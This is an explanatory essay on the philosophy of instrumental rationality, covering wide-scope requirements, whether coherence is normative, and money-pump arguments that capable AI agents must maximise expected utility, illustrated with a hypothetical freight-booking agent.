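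Diachronic requirements, which link attitudes at different times, create a further difficulty for the wide reading. Suppose rationality requires that if the agent intends on Monday to deliver by Friday and believes it must charter a plane to do so, then on Wednesday it intends to charter one. By Wednesday the agent can't change what it intended and believed on Monday, so it can satisfy the requirement only by intending to charter the plane. Philosophers have suggested other wordings, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it remains controversial whether any of them keeps the symmetry of the wide reading without turning back into a synchronic requirement, which concerns attitudes at a single time.

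### When the end cannot be given up

The same thing can happen at a single time if the agent is unable to change its end. Kieran Setiya used this possibility in 2007 to argue that the wide reading leads to bootstrapping after all, drawing on a 1975 paper by Patricia Greenspan. The ruler who believes that he will stay in power only if he intends to kill his rival again provides the example:

1. The ruler ought to give up his intention to stay in power, or give up his belief about what this takes, or intend to kill his rival.
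2. He is unable to give up the intention or the belief.
3. So intending to kill his rival is a necessary means to doing what he ought to do.
4. If someone ought to do something, they ought to take any necessary means to it.
5. So the ruler ought to intend to kill his rival.

Line 1 combines the wide-scope requirement with the assumption that people ought to do what it requires. Line 4 is called a transmission principle because it transmits "ought" from an end to its necessary means. Someone who thinks "ought" is too strong in line 1 can replace it with "has a reason to". If reasons also pass to necessary means, the ruler has a reason to intend the murder.

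Some less exotic cases also fit line 2. Way discusses a smoker who is psychologically unable to give up the intention to smoke. If smoking requires buying cigarettes, the argument implies that this person ought to intend to buy them, even if they ought not to smoke. For readers who doubt that anyone is so helpless, Way adds a case in which someone else wants you to intend to smoke and has the technology to make sure that you do, but will use it only if you are about to change your mind. Some critics think the problem is far more common, because changing one's mind takes time, and until an agent has done so, its old attitudes are as fixed as the ruler's.

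### Testing the premises

The simplest reply is to reject line 1's assumption that people ought to do what rationality requires, an assumption Broome came to doubt. Without it, the argument doesn't show that anyone ought to commit the murder. (This doesn't answer the symmetry objection, which is about the requirement itself.) But many philosophers want there to be some reason to be coherent, so they need another reply.

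Bratman says that we have a reason to be coherent only because we have a reason to govern ourselves. In his view, an agent that can't revise its end can't govern itself in that part of its life, so it has no reason to be coherent there. He accepts that the ruler would still be irrational not to intend the means, so he has to allow that people sometimes have no reason to avoid being irrational.

Brunero answers that being unable to change an end doesn't always prevent self-government. Suppose the ruler doesn't know that he can't change his ambition, and after careful reflection he decides to go ahead with the murder. He still seems to be governing himself. Bratman's reason would then still apply to him, and would pass to the intention to kill. Bratman could say that real self-government requires being able to decide otherwise, but he would then have to deny that careful deliberation is enough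 for it.

Other philosophers reject line 4. Broome offered Way a counterexample. You ought to see the doctor, and to do so you must take the day off work. But if you took the day off, you would watch television instead of seeing the doctor. It seems false that you ought to take the day off, even though doing so is necessary for something you ought to do. Way replies that we can limit the principle to means that are both necessary and sufficient. This excludes the doctor case, because taking the day off isn't sufficient for seeing the doctor. But the narrower principle still applies to someone who can't stop intending to smoke, because for them intending to buy cigarettes is both necessary and sufficient for being coherent.

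Way's own reply depends on a distinction between two kinds of reason for an attitude. Suppose a billionaire offers you a million dollars to intend to drink a toxin that will make you ill. The money is a benefit of having the intention, so it gives you a state-given reason to have it. The illness is an effect of drinking the toxin, which is what you would intend to do, so it gives you an object-given reason against the intention. Way argues that state-given reasons pass to necessary means, but object-given reasons need not.

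His example is Harry, who has good reason to give money to charity but can't bring himself to intend to give it unless he also intends to tell all his colleagues about it. Telling them isn't necessary for giving, since he will give the money before he can tell anyone, and it will only irritate them. So Harry has an object-given reason to intend to give but none to intend to tell. Something similar holds for beliefs. Sam will accept that humans descended from apes if she also accepts that this was part of God's plan, but she can have excellent evidence for the first claim and none for the second.

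Way then argues that the reason to be means-end coherent is object-given. If you ask why you should either stand in line for the rollercoaster or stop intending to ride it, the natural answer is that you can't ride without standing in line. This fact is about riding and standing in line, not about any benefit of having coherent intentions. If all reasons to be coherent are of this sort, line 4 doesn't apply to them, and the smoker has no reason to intend to buy cigarettes.

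This is probably the best reply for anyone who wants to keep both the wide reading and a reason to be coherent. But it depends on a distinction that, as Way admits, nobody has drawn precisely. It is also unavailable to those who say that agents should be coherent because coherence helps them succeed, which is how AI theorists usually defend coherence. They are pointing to a benefit of being coherent, and Way accepts that reasons of this kind do pass to necessary means.

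Rippon's reply to Raz doesn't answer Setiya's argument. By rejecting Raz's principle about reasons to do one thing or another, Rippon argues that you can have a reason to be coherent without having a reason either to take the means or to drop the end. Setiya's argument relies only on the principle about necessary means, because the ruler has just one option left.

### A machine whose goal is fixed

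Greenspan and Setiya were writing about people, so applying their argument to machines is an extrapolation. Suppose engineers build the freight agent so that nothing it learns or thinks can remove its intention to deliver by Friday. On Wednesday it believes, on good evidence, that it needs the plane. Without new evidence, it can give up that belief only by wishful thinking. Its only good way to become coherent is to charter the plane, which the narrow reading also requires. The wide reading therefore leaves this machine no more freedom than the narrow one.

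This is so even if Way is right about reasons. His reply shows at most that the machine has no reason to charter the plane, and that doesn't give it another way to become coherent. To predict what the machine will do, we can therefore ignore whether "ought" transmits from ends to means and ask which of its attitudes can change. If its skill at matching means to ends keeps it coherent, and its beliefs follow the evidence, it will pay for the plane at any price.

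But this goal is fixed because the engineers fixed it, not because the machine is means-end rational, so the case is no evidence that capable agents will come to have fixed goals. It shows how much difference a fixed goal makes once an agent has one. It also matters whether the machine cannot drop the goal or merely tends not to, because line 2 of the argument is about inability. A machine that usually keeps its goals but can revise them when pursuing them would require a large enough sacrifice still has the option that the wide reading allows.

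It also matters which goal the engineers fix. If they fix only the final end of keeping the customer, the agent can still give up the Friday deadline when a late delivery and an apology would do just as well. Each end they fix and each means they forbid leaves the agent fewer ways to become coherent. Suppose they fix the Friday deadline and also make it impossible for the agent to intend to spend more than a shipment is worth. The agent then can neither drop the end nor intend the means. Unless another ship becomes available, it will either stay incoherent or persuade itself that it doesn't need the plane.

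## Whether there is any reason to be coherent

Suppose an agent can neither drop its Friday deadline nor pay for the plane it needs to meet that deadline. Its owners may not mind that it is incoherent, since a coherent agent with the same deadline would have bought the plane. So it is unclear what is wrong with incoherence itself, apart from the harm it sometimes does.

Philosophers usually frame this as the question of whether rationality is normative. Way's *Two Accounts of the Normativity of Rationality* counts morality and prudence as normative in the relevant sense, but not etiquette or freemasonry. The rules of a Masonic lodge do not by themselves give anyone a reason to do anything. A review of Benjamin Kiesewetter's *The Normativity of Rationality* points out that if being rational just means responding correctly to reasons, we trivially have reason to be rational. The question is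 harder for means-end coherence, because an agent can be incoherent whatever its reasons are.

### Raz on the myth of instrumental rationality

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, separates our reasons for taking means from the ends we happen to have. His character Annabel cares only about her career, not about feeding her two-year-old. She still has a reason to buy food because she has a reason to feed the child. But a would-be murderer does not gain a reason to buy poison by making the killing his goal. Raz does allow that goals can affect our reasons, since only a stamp collector has much reason to buy a rare stamp. But he thinks they do so only if they are worth pursuing.

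Still, something has gone wrong with a woman who has resolved to buy a car, knows she must make an offer to get it, and says she never intends to make one. Raz calls this an executive defect, meaning that her capacity to act as an agent is working badly. The process is defective even when the result is good. A would-be poisoner who never buys the poison is also functioning badly, although everyone is better off. Raz denies that such a person has any reason to repair the incoherence.

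Raz defends this with the case of contradictory beliefs. When we find a contradiction among our beliefs, we learn that at least one of them is false, but we already knew that some of our beliefs were false. The discovery doesn't tell us which one to give up, and giving up all of them could lose us several true ones. The sorites paradox is an example. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, yet a million grains can make a heap. These claims conflict, but nobody ought to drop one at random. Raz thinks the same is true of conflicts involving intentions.

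Raz doesn't think that failing to intend the means is always a defect, either. In a reply to his critics, *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005), he describes a smoker whose attempts to cut down have all failed. The smoker now believes that the only way to give up is to stop altogether, but he is still working up the nerve to do it. Raz doesn't consider him irrational yet, even though he does not yet intend what he believes is the only means to his goal.

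The "myth" in Raz's title is that a special kind of rationality governs means and ends. Suppose a teacher believes she ought to care about how well she teaches, but out of weakness of will she doesn't. Another teacher does care, and believes that detailed comments on essays are essential, but out of weakness of will she never writes any. Only the second fails to take the means to an end she has. Raz thinks both fall short of the same standard, so the second teacher's failure is not distinctive.

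In *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet* (2005), David Sobel gives what seems a fair reply to Raz's claim that instrumental irrationality doesn't exist. He answers that a failing can be real even if it also occurs elsewhere. We could widen the category of instrumental rationality to include adopting the ends that we recommend to ourselves. Sobel says that failures of this kind are like invalid reasoning, while failing to see what is valuable is like reasoning from false premises.

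Whatever we call the underlying capacity, Raz includes in it both the ability to stick with a decision and the ability to re-examine one when appropriate, so dithering and pig-headedness are both failures of it. On this account, an agent can get better at carrying out its aims without becoming more stubborn about them.

### Incoherence as a sign of some other mistake

According to Sylvan's *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz's objections turned out to be special cases of a wider worry about coherence. In *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?* (2008), Kolodny uses the term "Myth of Formal Coherence" for the idea that some requirements "demand just that our beliefs and intentions be formally coherent". He thinks we have reasons for and against particular attitudes, but no further reason to make them fit together. Kiesewetter and Errol Lord have defended similar views.

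They still have to explain why incoherence always looks like a fault. Their answer is that an incoherent agent is guaranteed to be making some other mistake. If the madman who intends to start a nuclear war doesn't intend the means, his mistake is that he intends to start the war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs an argument that something like this is true in every case. Applied to the freight agent, it runs as follows:

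1. Either the agent ought not to believe that it needs the plane, or it ought to believe this.
2. Either it ought not to intend to deliver by Friday, or it ought to intend this.
3. If it ought to have both the belief and the end, it ought to intend to charter the plane.
4. So it has a belief it ought not to have, or an end it ought not to have, or it lacks an intention it ought to have.

Line 2 is the problem, because many ends are optional. Suppose you ought to take a can of beans from a shelf, and the can on the left is exactly as good as the one on the right. You intend to take the left can and believe that you must intend to reach left to get it, but you don't intend to reach left. Your belief is true, your choice of the left can is permissible, and you have no obligation to intend to reach left, since you could take the other can. None of your attitudes is a mistake on its own, but you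 are incoherent. The Friday deadline may well be optional in the same way, if Thursday or Saturday would have been just as good when the agent chose it.

Broome and Brunero have both argued against a possible reply, that intending to take the left can breaks the tie, so that you now ought to reach left. This reply is a mild form of bootstrapping.

A subtler reply compares combinations of intentions. If you don't intend to reach left, you ought to expect not to get the left can. Intending to get it is then pointless, and there is always some reason not to have a pointless intention. So you would do better to have neither intention than to intend to get the left can without intending to reach left. This reply works for the beans example, but it assumes that people ought always to know what they don't intend, which is doubtful.

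Both versions also have trouble explaining why someone who becomes coherent in the wrong way seems to get something right. Suppose a doctor ought to intend to cure a patient and to intend to operate, but has only the first intention. She becomes coherent by dropping it. Perhaps she has done one thing she ought to do, because having the right intentions requires being coherent. But by the same reasoning, someone who ought to post a letter ought to post it or burn it, and so does one thing they ought to do by burning it.

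Kolodny also tries to explain why coherence seems binding if there is no reason for it. According to his "transparency account", an incoherent agent can know that it ought to change some attitude, and so ought to form a view about which one. Suppose the freight agent concludes that it has most reason to give up the deadline. If we then tell it that rationality requires this, we only remind it of what it already believes about its reasons. The requirement seems binding because the agent believes those reasons are real. It may be wrong about them, so Kolodny says that rationality is only apparently normative.

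The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Kolodny's account with the case of a woman who intends to kill her boss and believes that to do so she must intend to poison the office coffee. She knows that she ought to give up the murder, but she decides to poison the coffee instead. She is ignoring both her reasons and her own view of them. Even so, she seems to have met some standard she was violating before, and Kolodny's account cannot explain what that standard is.

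### Reasons offered for coherence itself

Other philosophers look for a reason to be coherent as such. Such a reason would have to apply to beliefs and intentions together, although we normally support a belief with evidence and an intention with the value of what we intend. It would also have to be strong enough to make incoherence always a fault.

Way suggests that the reason to be coherent is that incoherence wastes effort. An agent that intends an end keeps track of its progress and stays ready to act. If the freight agent is never going to charter the plane, it wastes effort when it checks the weather in Anchorage or keeps a loading bay free. But the waste may be tiny, and it hardly explains why incoherence would always be a serious fault. Raz, discussing a different proposal, observes that people who pursue an impossible goal can spend a great deal of effort on it, while an incoherent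 person avoids this because they don't intend to take the steps. Avoiding waste also looks like a state-given reason, so by Way's own account it would also be a reason to do whatever avoiding waste requires. The ruler who cannot give up his ambition would then have some reason to intend the murder.

Bratman's appeal to self-government rests on the view that we have reason to value it for its own sake. An incoherent person is like a committee that votes to build a bridge but rejects every way of paying for it. On this view, each lapse matters because it is a small failure of self-government. It is less clear that this reason applies to every agent. Most of us care about running our own lives, but we would need a further argument to show that self-government has any value for a booking system.

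Worsnip thinks considerations of coherence are reasons to deliberate in a certain way. When the freight agent reviews its options on Wednesday, it should consider both chartering the plane and dropping the deadline, but rule out the incoherent combination. Worsnip thinks it is simply fitting to deliberate within such limits, and he doesn't derive this from any further benefit. Someone who asked why coherence matters may feel that he has only restated the norm, but every chain of reasons has to stop somewhere, and his view at least applies on every occasion. It also leaves the agent free to choose between chartering the plane and dropping the deadline.

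Wallace traces the agent's irrationality to its beliefs. He holds that we can intend only what we believe to be possible. If the freight agent knows what it does and doesn't intend, it has three inconsistent beliefs: that it can deliver by Friday, that it can do so only if it intends to charter the plane, and that it does not intend to charter it. Raz doubts that one false belief is bad enough to explain the irrationality.

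On a related account, intending to do something only rules out believing that you won't do it. The agent has excellent evidence that it doesn't intend to charter the plane, and it believes that without that intention it won't deliver by Friday. The normal response to good evidence is to accept what follows, so the agent should conclude that it won't deliver by Friday. On this account, an agent that accepts that conclusion has given up the goal. Abandoning the goal would then be the only reasonable response, which most philosophers find hard to believe.

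Daniel Fogal questions the assumption that rationality consists of strict requirements, and proposes that we think of it in terms of pressures. Sylvan accepts this part of Fogal's view and describes an instrumental pressure as an apparent reason to intend the means, which arises from having the end and from how the means appear to the agent. A pressure, unlike a requirement, can be stronger or weaker, and other pressures can outweigh it. The freight agent's deadline would then put pressure on it to use the plane, while its belief about the cost would put pressure on it to give up the deadline. This makes it easy to see why an agent should sometimes revise its goals. But if every pressure can be outweighed, it is harder to explain why a person who intends an end and refuses the only means always seems to be making a mistake.

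### What it takes to have an end

Another tradition holds that an agent must be at least somewhat coherent to have ends at all. If it never took the means to something and felt no conflict about this, that thing would not be its end. Raz thinks this is nearly true of simple ends, such as drinking now from a glass on one's desk, but that most ends are complicated enough to make means-end incoherence possible. Someone who wants to learn the piano may have bought one, feel guilty about not practising and keep promising to start. They have enough of the usual attitudes for us to say that learning the piano is their end, even if they are not practising this month.

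Christine Korsgaard, who draws on Kant, gives two arguments of this kind. The first is that willing an end commits you to taking the means to it, so if you don't take them, you break your own commitment. She has to allow that people can break this commitment while still having it, since otherwise nobody could be incoherent. But people sometimes pursue an end while seeing nothing good in it, as Wallace's midnight rum buyers perhaps do. It is doubtful that such people will the end in Korsgaard's sense, yet they can be coherent or incoherent in pursuing it.

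Korsgaard's second argument is about agency as a whole. Suppose timidity, idleness or depression always stops you from taking the means to your ends. Then one desire after another moves you, and you don't will anything. She concludes that "I, considered as an agent, do not exist" in this condition.

This may well be true of someone who is always diverted from their ends. But Kolodny and others have pointed out that it gives you no reason to take the means on a particular occasion, because one lapse doesn't threaten your existence as an agent. The argument supports a general competence at matching means to ends, which any agent needs to some degree, but not perfect coherence. It also doesn't count against giving up an end after considering what you would have to sacrifice for it, since an agent that does this isn't simply acting on whichever desire comes next.

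### Dispositions and single occasions

Many defences of coherence appeal to its usefulness. Raz says that people prone to instrumental irrationality are less likely to achieve their ends, whatever those are. This is a reason to be disposed to coherence, but Kolodny stresses that it doesn't follow that we have a reason to be coherent on each occasion. Similarly, a household can have good reason to fit a sensitive smoke alarm without having any reason to want it to ring whenever someone burns the toast.

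Kolodny also doubts that we have much reason to be disposed to coherence as such. This disposition may lead us to become coherent by keeping a bad end and taking the means to it, or by giving up a good end because the means are tedious. Because it does not favor good revisions over bad ones, it will not obviously bring us closer to doing what we have reason to do.

Someone who designs an agent chooses dispositions, so a reason that fails to apply on every occasion may be all they need. But Kolodny's doubt affects them directly. Suppose a hundred crates miss their ships. In ninety cases a truck costing £100 will still get the crate there on time, and in the other ten only a £15,000 plane will. A late crate costs the company £1,000. The designer considers four agents:

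| Agent | What it does when a crate misses its ship | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | always keeps the deadline and takes the means | £159,000 |
| Fickle | always drops the deadline | £100,000 |
| Comparing | takes the means if they cost less than being late, and otherwise drops the deadline | £19,000 |
| Forgetful | does the same, but in five of the truck cases keeps the deadline and never intends to book the truck | £23,500 |

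The first three agents are never incoherent, yet their costs differ by a factor of eight. The forgetful agent is incoherent five times, but it costs far less than the stubborn or fickle agent. Different figures could change the order, and a designer would prefer to cure the forgetfulness. But the example shows that a designer who wants good results has to care about how the agent resolves its conflicts, because coherence alone doesn't guarantee that it resolves them well.

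A designer also can't make an agent coherent just by giving it another goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point by adapting a Lewis Carroll story in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but refuses to draw the conclusion, however many premises Achilles adds. If an agent doesn't apply means-end reasoning to its ends, and we give it the further end of being instrumentally rational, it won't take the means to that end either. Means-end reasoning has to be part of how the agent handles whatever goals it has.

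If some of the agent's goals may turn out to be bad, the designer's reason for giving it a disposition to be coherent is even less of a reason to want that disposition to operate on a particular occasion. We may want an agent to be good at carrying out plans in general and still be relieved when it bungles a harmful one. It would be safer, though, to build an agent that gives up the harmful plan, and such an agent would be just as coherent.

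## The argument that a capable agent must maximise expected utility

AI theorists usually mean more by coherence than fitting means to ends. They expect a capable agent to rank its options so consistently that it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. In his 2008 lecture, Omohundro said that any agent that doesn't do this is open to exploitation, meaning that it can lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the case at greater length in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), arguing that an agent whose choices don't fit this pattern must be giving up something it wants.

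### The steps of the argument

With each step written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. If an agent's preferences violate any of four axioms, some series of choices, each acceptable to the agent, will leave it with a sure loss.
2. A sufficiently capable agent will not be open to sure losses.
3. So a sufficiently capable agent's preferences will satisfy the four axioms.
4. Any agent whose preferences satisfy the four axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility.
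5. So a sufficiently capable agent will act as if it were maximising expected utility.

An agent suffers a sure loss when it follows a dominated strategy. It ends up worse off than it could have been in some respect it cares about, and better off in none.

Thought experiments called money pumps support line 1, and line 4 is a theorem. Line 2 is a prediction about capable agents. Omohundro supports it by pointing out that rivals can only punish the weaknesses they are currently exploiting, whereas a self-improving AI could search its own design for every possible weakness and remove it if doing so took few enough resources. Whether capable agents would do this is a large question, but even if they would, the argument fails if an agent can violate an axiom without being open to a sure loss.

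### The four axioms and the theorem

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery too. X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y means that it strictly prefers X. The expression pX + (1 − p)Z stands for a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are usually stated like this:

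| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries. | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X |
| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z. | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Independence | Mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one it prefers. | If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z whenever 0 < p < 1 |
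| Continuity | If Y lies between X and Z, a good enough chance of X is worth some risk of Z, and a bad enough chance is not. | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z for some p and q between 0 and 1 |

The theorem says that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any lotteries L and M,

L ≽ M if and only if Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω)

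Here L(ω) is the probability that L gives the outcome ω, so each sum is an expected utility. Mathematicians call the result a representation theorem because it shows when a function can represent a set of preferences. *Math for AI safety* adds that u is unique except that we can replace it with au + b, where a is positive. This is why either set of numbers could represent the preferences of the traveller choosing between cities.

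The theorem implies only that the agent's preferences match such numbers, not that the agent calculates with them. It also doesn't involve trades or losses, so it can't show whether violating an axiom would leave the agent worse off.

### Three pence for nothing

Suppose the freight agent is choosing between three carriers. It compares them on price, speed and reliability, and prefers whichever of two carriers is better on at least two of these. The carriers rank as follows:

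| | Price | Speed | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Carrier B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Carrier C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

A beats B on price and speed, B beats C on price and reliability, and C beats A on speed and reliability. An agent that prefers whichever option wins on more criteria therefore has cyclic preferences: A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson mentions a rule of this kind among several ways in which people might acquire such preferences.

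The agent has a booking with A. A broker offers to switch it to C for a penny, and since the agent prefers C to A, it pays. The broker then offers B for another penny, and the agent pays again because it prefers B to C. Finally, the broker offers A for a third penny, and the agent pays because it prefers A to B. It now has the booking it started with and three pence less. It could have kept the booking and the money by ignoring the broker. The broker can repeat these trades, and a hundred rounds would cost the agent £3.

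The penny stands for any amount small enough that the agent would pay it. Gustafsson assumes that an agent who strictly prefers one thing to another would give up at least a little to get the thing it prefers. Without this assumption, an agent could avoid the loss by never paying for anything.

### If the agent sees the offers coming

This version works only on a short-sighted agent. An agent that knows about all three offers in advance can work backwards from the last. It sees that if it ever holds B, it will pay to return to A, so accepting B means ending up with A and three pence less. It would rather keep C, so it pays one penny for C and stops. The penny isn't wasted, because the agent prefers C to A even after paying it.

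Gustafsson calls a version that works on agents with foresight the Upfront Money Pump. In this version, the broker announces three offers in advance, and accepting any of them ends the matter:

1. The agent can pay a penny and keep A.
2. If it refuses, it can switch to B for free.
3. If it refuses again, it can switch to C for free. If it refuses this too, it keeps A for free.

The agent again works backwards. At the third offer it would take C, because it prefers C to A. So at the second offer it is choosing between B and C, and it would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A less a penny. It prefers A even at that price, so it pays, although it could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. With a longer series of offers, Gustafsson gets the agent to pay over $1,000,000. He blames the agent's preferences, because they stop it from relying on itself to refuse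 the later offers. He doesn't fault its choice at the first offer, which makes sense given those preferences.

The argument against cyclic preferences is therefore strong, but the transitivity axiom rules out more than cycles. An agent could prefer A to B and B to C without having any preference between A and C. It would violate transitivity, but its strict preferences would not form a cycle that the broker could exploit. Gustafsson's further argument against such preferences depends on completeness.

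### Independence

The idea behind independence seems plausible at first. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, also by Gustafsson, describes a coin toss that decides whether you travel to Freedonia or Sylvania. Adding spending money to the Freedonia trip makes the whole prospect better, because one outcome has improved and nothing else has changed.

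Yet many people's choices violate the axiom. In Yudkowsky's version of a famous experiment, known as the Allais paradox, people first choose between these gambles:

- 1A: a certain $1 million
- 1B: a 90% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing

A separate group chooses between two others:

- 2A: a 50% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing
- 2B: a 45% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing

Most people prefer 1A in the first case and 2B in the second. No utility function fits both preferences. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million has a utility of v, the first preference requires 0.9v to be less than 1. The second requires 0.45v to be more than 0.5, which means 0.9v is more than 1.

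The second pair of gambles is a coin toss for the chance to play the first pair, and Yudkowsky uses this to build a money pump. A switch is set to A. Someone will soon toss a coin, and if it lands tails you will play 1A or 1B, depending on the switch. Before the toss you are in effect choosing between 2A and 2B, so you pay a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, you are then choosing between 1A and 1B, so you pay another penny to move the switch back to A.

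Someone with foresight would not pay the first penny, because they would know that they were going to move the switch back. But Gustafsson has a version that exploits them too. Suppose the switch starts at B. You know that if the coin lands tails, you can and will move it to A for free. Not paying now therefore amounts to having 2A, and you prefer 2B, so you pay a penny to lock the switch at B. Whichever way the coin lands, you are a penny worse off than if you had left the switch alone throughout, which would have given you 2B for free.

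This shows only that it is costly to prefer X to Y while preferring the mixture containing Y to the mixture containing X. The axiom demands more, since someone who prefers X to Y must also prefer the mixture containing X. There are two other ways to violate it:

- The agent prefers X to Y but is indifferent between the mixtures. Gustafsson handles this by making X slightly worse, so slightly that the agent still prefers it to Y. The mixture containing the worsened X must be worse than the mixture containing X, and so, by transitivity, worse than the mixture containing Y. This gives us the kind of preferences that the locked switch exploits.
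- The agent prefers X to Y but neither prefers one mixture to the other nor is indifferent between them. Gustafsson's only answer to this is that completeness forbids it.

His case for the full axiom therefore relies on both transitivity and completeness. His argument for transitivity also relies on completeness, and his argument for continuity relies on all the other axioms. Completeness needs a justification that doesn't rely on the other axioms, and whether an agent can safely do without it is disputed.

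All these arguments also assume that at each point an agent considers only what it can still bring about. *On The Independence Axiom*, a post from March 2026, traces the best argument for independence to a 1988 result by Peter Hammond. He showed that independence follows if an agent always carries out its plans and always considers only the remaining possibilities when it chooses. The post keeps the first condition and drops the second. An agent that plans to leave the switch at B, and then turns down the certain million because that was the plan, can't be exploited by the person offering the trade. Edward McClennen called this "resolute choice".

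Gustafsson replies that turning down the million is irrational if the agent prefers the million at that moment. If the agent avoids the problem by changing its preferences to suit the plan, he takes this as a sign that its original preferences were at fault. He may be right about rationality. But the argument about AI has to predict how capable agents will behave, and line 2 is only the claim that they will avoid sure losses. A resolute agent avoids this sure loss, so even if sticking to its plan is irrational, line 2 doesn't imply that a capable agent will obey independence.

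Many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from a jar they know is half red than from one whose mixture they don't know. In March 2026, Elga and Gustafsson argued in *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* that, under very general conditions, an agent that prefers either known or unknown odds is open to a money pump.

### Continuity and sure losses

Gustafsson describes someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but who will not accept any risk of death to get the second bar. This person violates continuity, which requires them to accept the risk if it is small enough.

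Now suppose they are about to get two candy bars along with a small risk of death. They would rather have one bar with no risk. They would also rather give up a penny and have two bars than keep the penny and have one. So they will pay the penny to remove the risk, whether it is one in ten or one in a trillion.

This may be strange, but it isn't a sure loss, since the penny always buys a little safety. Gustafsson therefore calls his argument for continuity "almost" a money-pump argument. It needs the extra principle that an agent should not pay a fixed price for an arbitrarily small change in its chances, and he concedes that this may be less plausible than the ban on sure losses. He considers it fanatical to pay any finite amount for the tiniest improvement in the odds, as someone who valued one outcome infinitely more than another should be willing to do. But that person would still get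 something for the money, so line 1 is unsupported for continuity as it stands.

This gap could matter in practice, because a designer might want an AI system to treat some outcomes as unacceptable at any odds. Suppose the freight agent ranks its options by the chance that someone will be killed and uses profit only to break ties. No single utility function can represent this ranking. The agent would be impractical, since almost every shipment carries some risk and it would give up any amount of profit to reduce that risk slightly. But its preferences satisfy the other three axioms, and it never pays for something it could have kept for free.

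### What the theorems prove

Writers on AI often say that "coherence theorems" establish line 1. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), went through the results that they cite. He was looking for a theorem that says what they need: that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. He found none. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies at all, and the others fall short in different ways:

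| Result | What it establishes | Why it doesn't establish line 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Savage's theorem | A similar result that also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | It doesn't mention losses |
| Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Another representation theorem | It doesn't mention losses |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent will accept bets that guarantee a net loss if its degrees of belief break the laws of probability, or if it updates them in the wrong way | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
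| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms have the same structure as probabilities | It mentions neither losses nor preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that rules nothing out | It assumes completeness and transitivity |

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that a capable agent must maximise expected utility. Yudkowsky calls it the real argument for expected utility, although he admits he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. He adds in a footnote that his own examples are not theorems, only intuitive arguments that such theorems ought to exist. But an agent with incomplete preferences doesn't satisfy the assumptions of the complete class theorem, so the theorem can't show that this agent will suffer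 losses.

EJT traces the mistake to Omohundro's 2007 paper on self-improving AI, which tried to derive the expected utility theorem from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. According to EJT, Omohundro overlooked completeness, and so assumed that an agent without preference cycles must rank everything in a single order. He also overlooked continuity. He relied on an argument by the economist Jerry Green to justify independence, but Green had assumed all the other axioms and described his result as only qualified support for it.

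Money-pump arguments connect the axioms to losses, but EJT stresses that they are not theorems, because they need substantive assumptions that could be false. Gustafsson assumes, for example, that an agent ignores options it has already passed up.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *There are no coherence theorems* objected that, by the same reasoning, one could say there are no impossibility theorems about voting, since Arrow's theorem also has assumptions that don't always hold. The reply was that the post uses earlier writers' definition of a coherence theorem, and that nothing fits it. The dispute is partly about words. *Math for AI safety*, written in September 2026, still calls von Neumann and Morgenstern's result a coherence theorem, using the term for any theorem that derives utility maximisation from axioms about preferences, and in that sense there are several.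 One could also turn a money pump into a theorem by writing its assumptions into the statement. But the theorem would then apply only to agents that satisfy those assumptions, and we would still need a reason to think that capable AI systems will.

### Which preference should change

The pump against cyclic preferences is the most secure part of the argument, but it doesn't tell the freight agent which carrier to prefer. Reversing any one of its three preferences would break the circle:

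| Preference it reverses | New order | When this would make sense |
|---|---|---|
| C ≻ A | A ≻ B ≻ C | Price matters most |
| A ≻ B | B ≻ C ≻ A | Reliability matters most |
| B ≻ C | C ≻ A ≻ B | Speed matters most |

Yudkowsky makes the same point about pizza toppings. Leaving ties aside, there are eight possible patterns of preference among three toppings. Six are consistent orders, and any of them would protect the buyer from paying for a series of swaps that leads back to the original topping. The money pump therefore rules out only the two circular patterns.

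Omohundro and Yudkowsky don't discuss the scope of this requirement, so it is an interpretation to call it wide-scope. But the alternative works badly. In the notation that Broome's formulas used for means and ends, with R for what rationality requires, the two readings of transitivity are:

- Narrow: (A ≻ B & B ≻ C) → R(A ≻ C)
- Wide: R((A ≻ B & B ≻ C) → A ≻ C)

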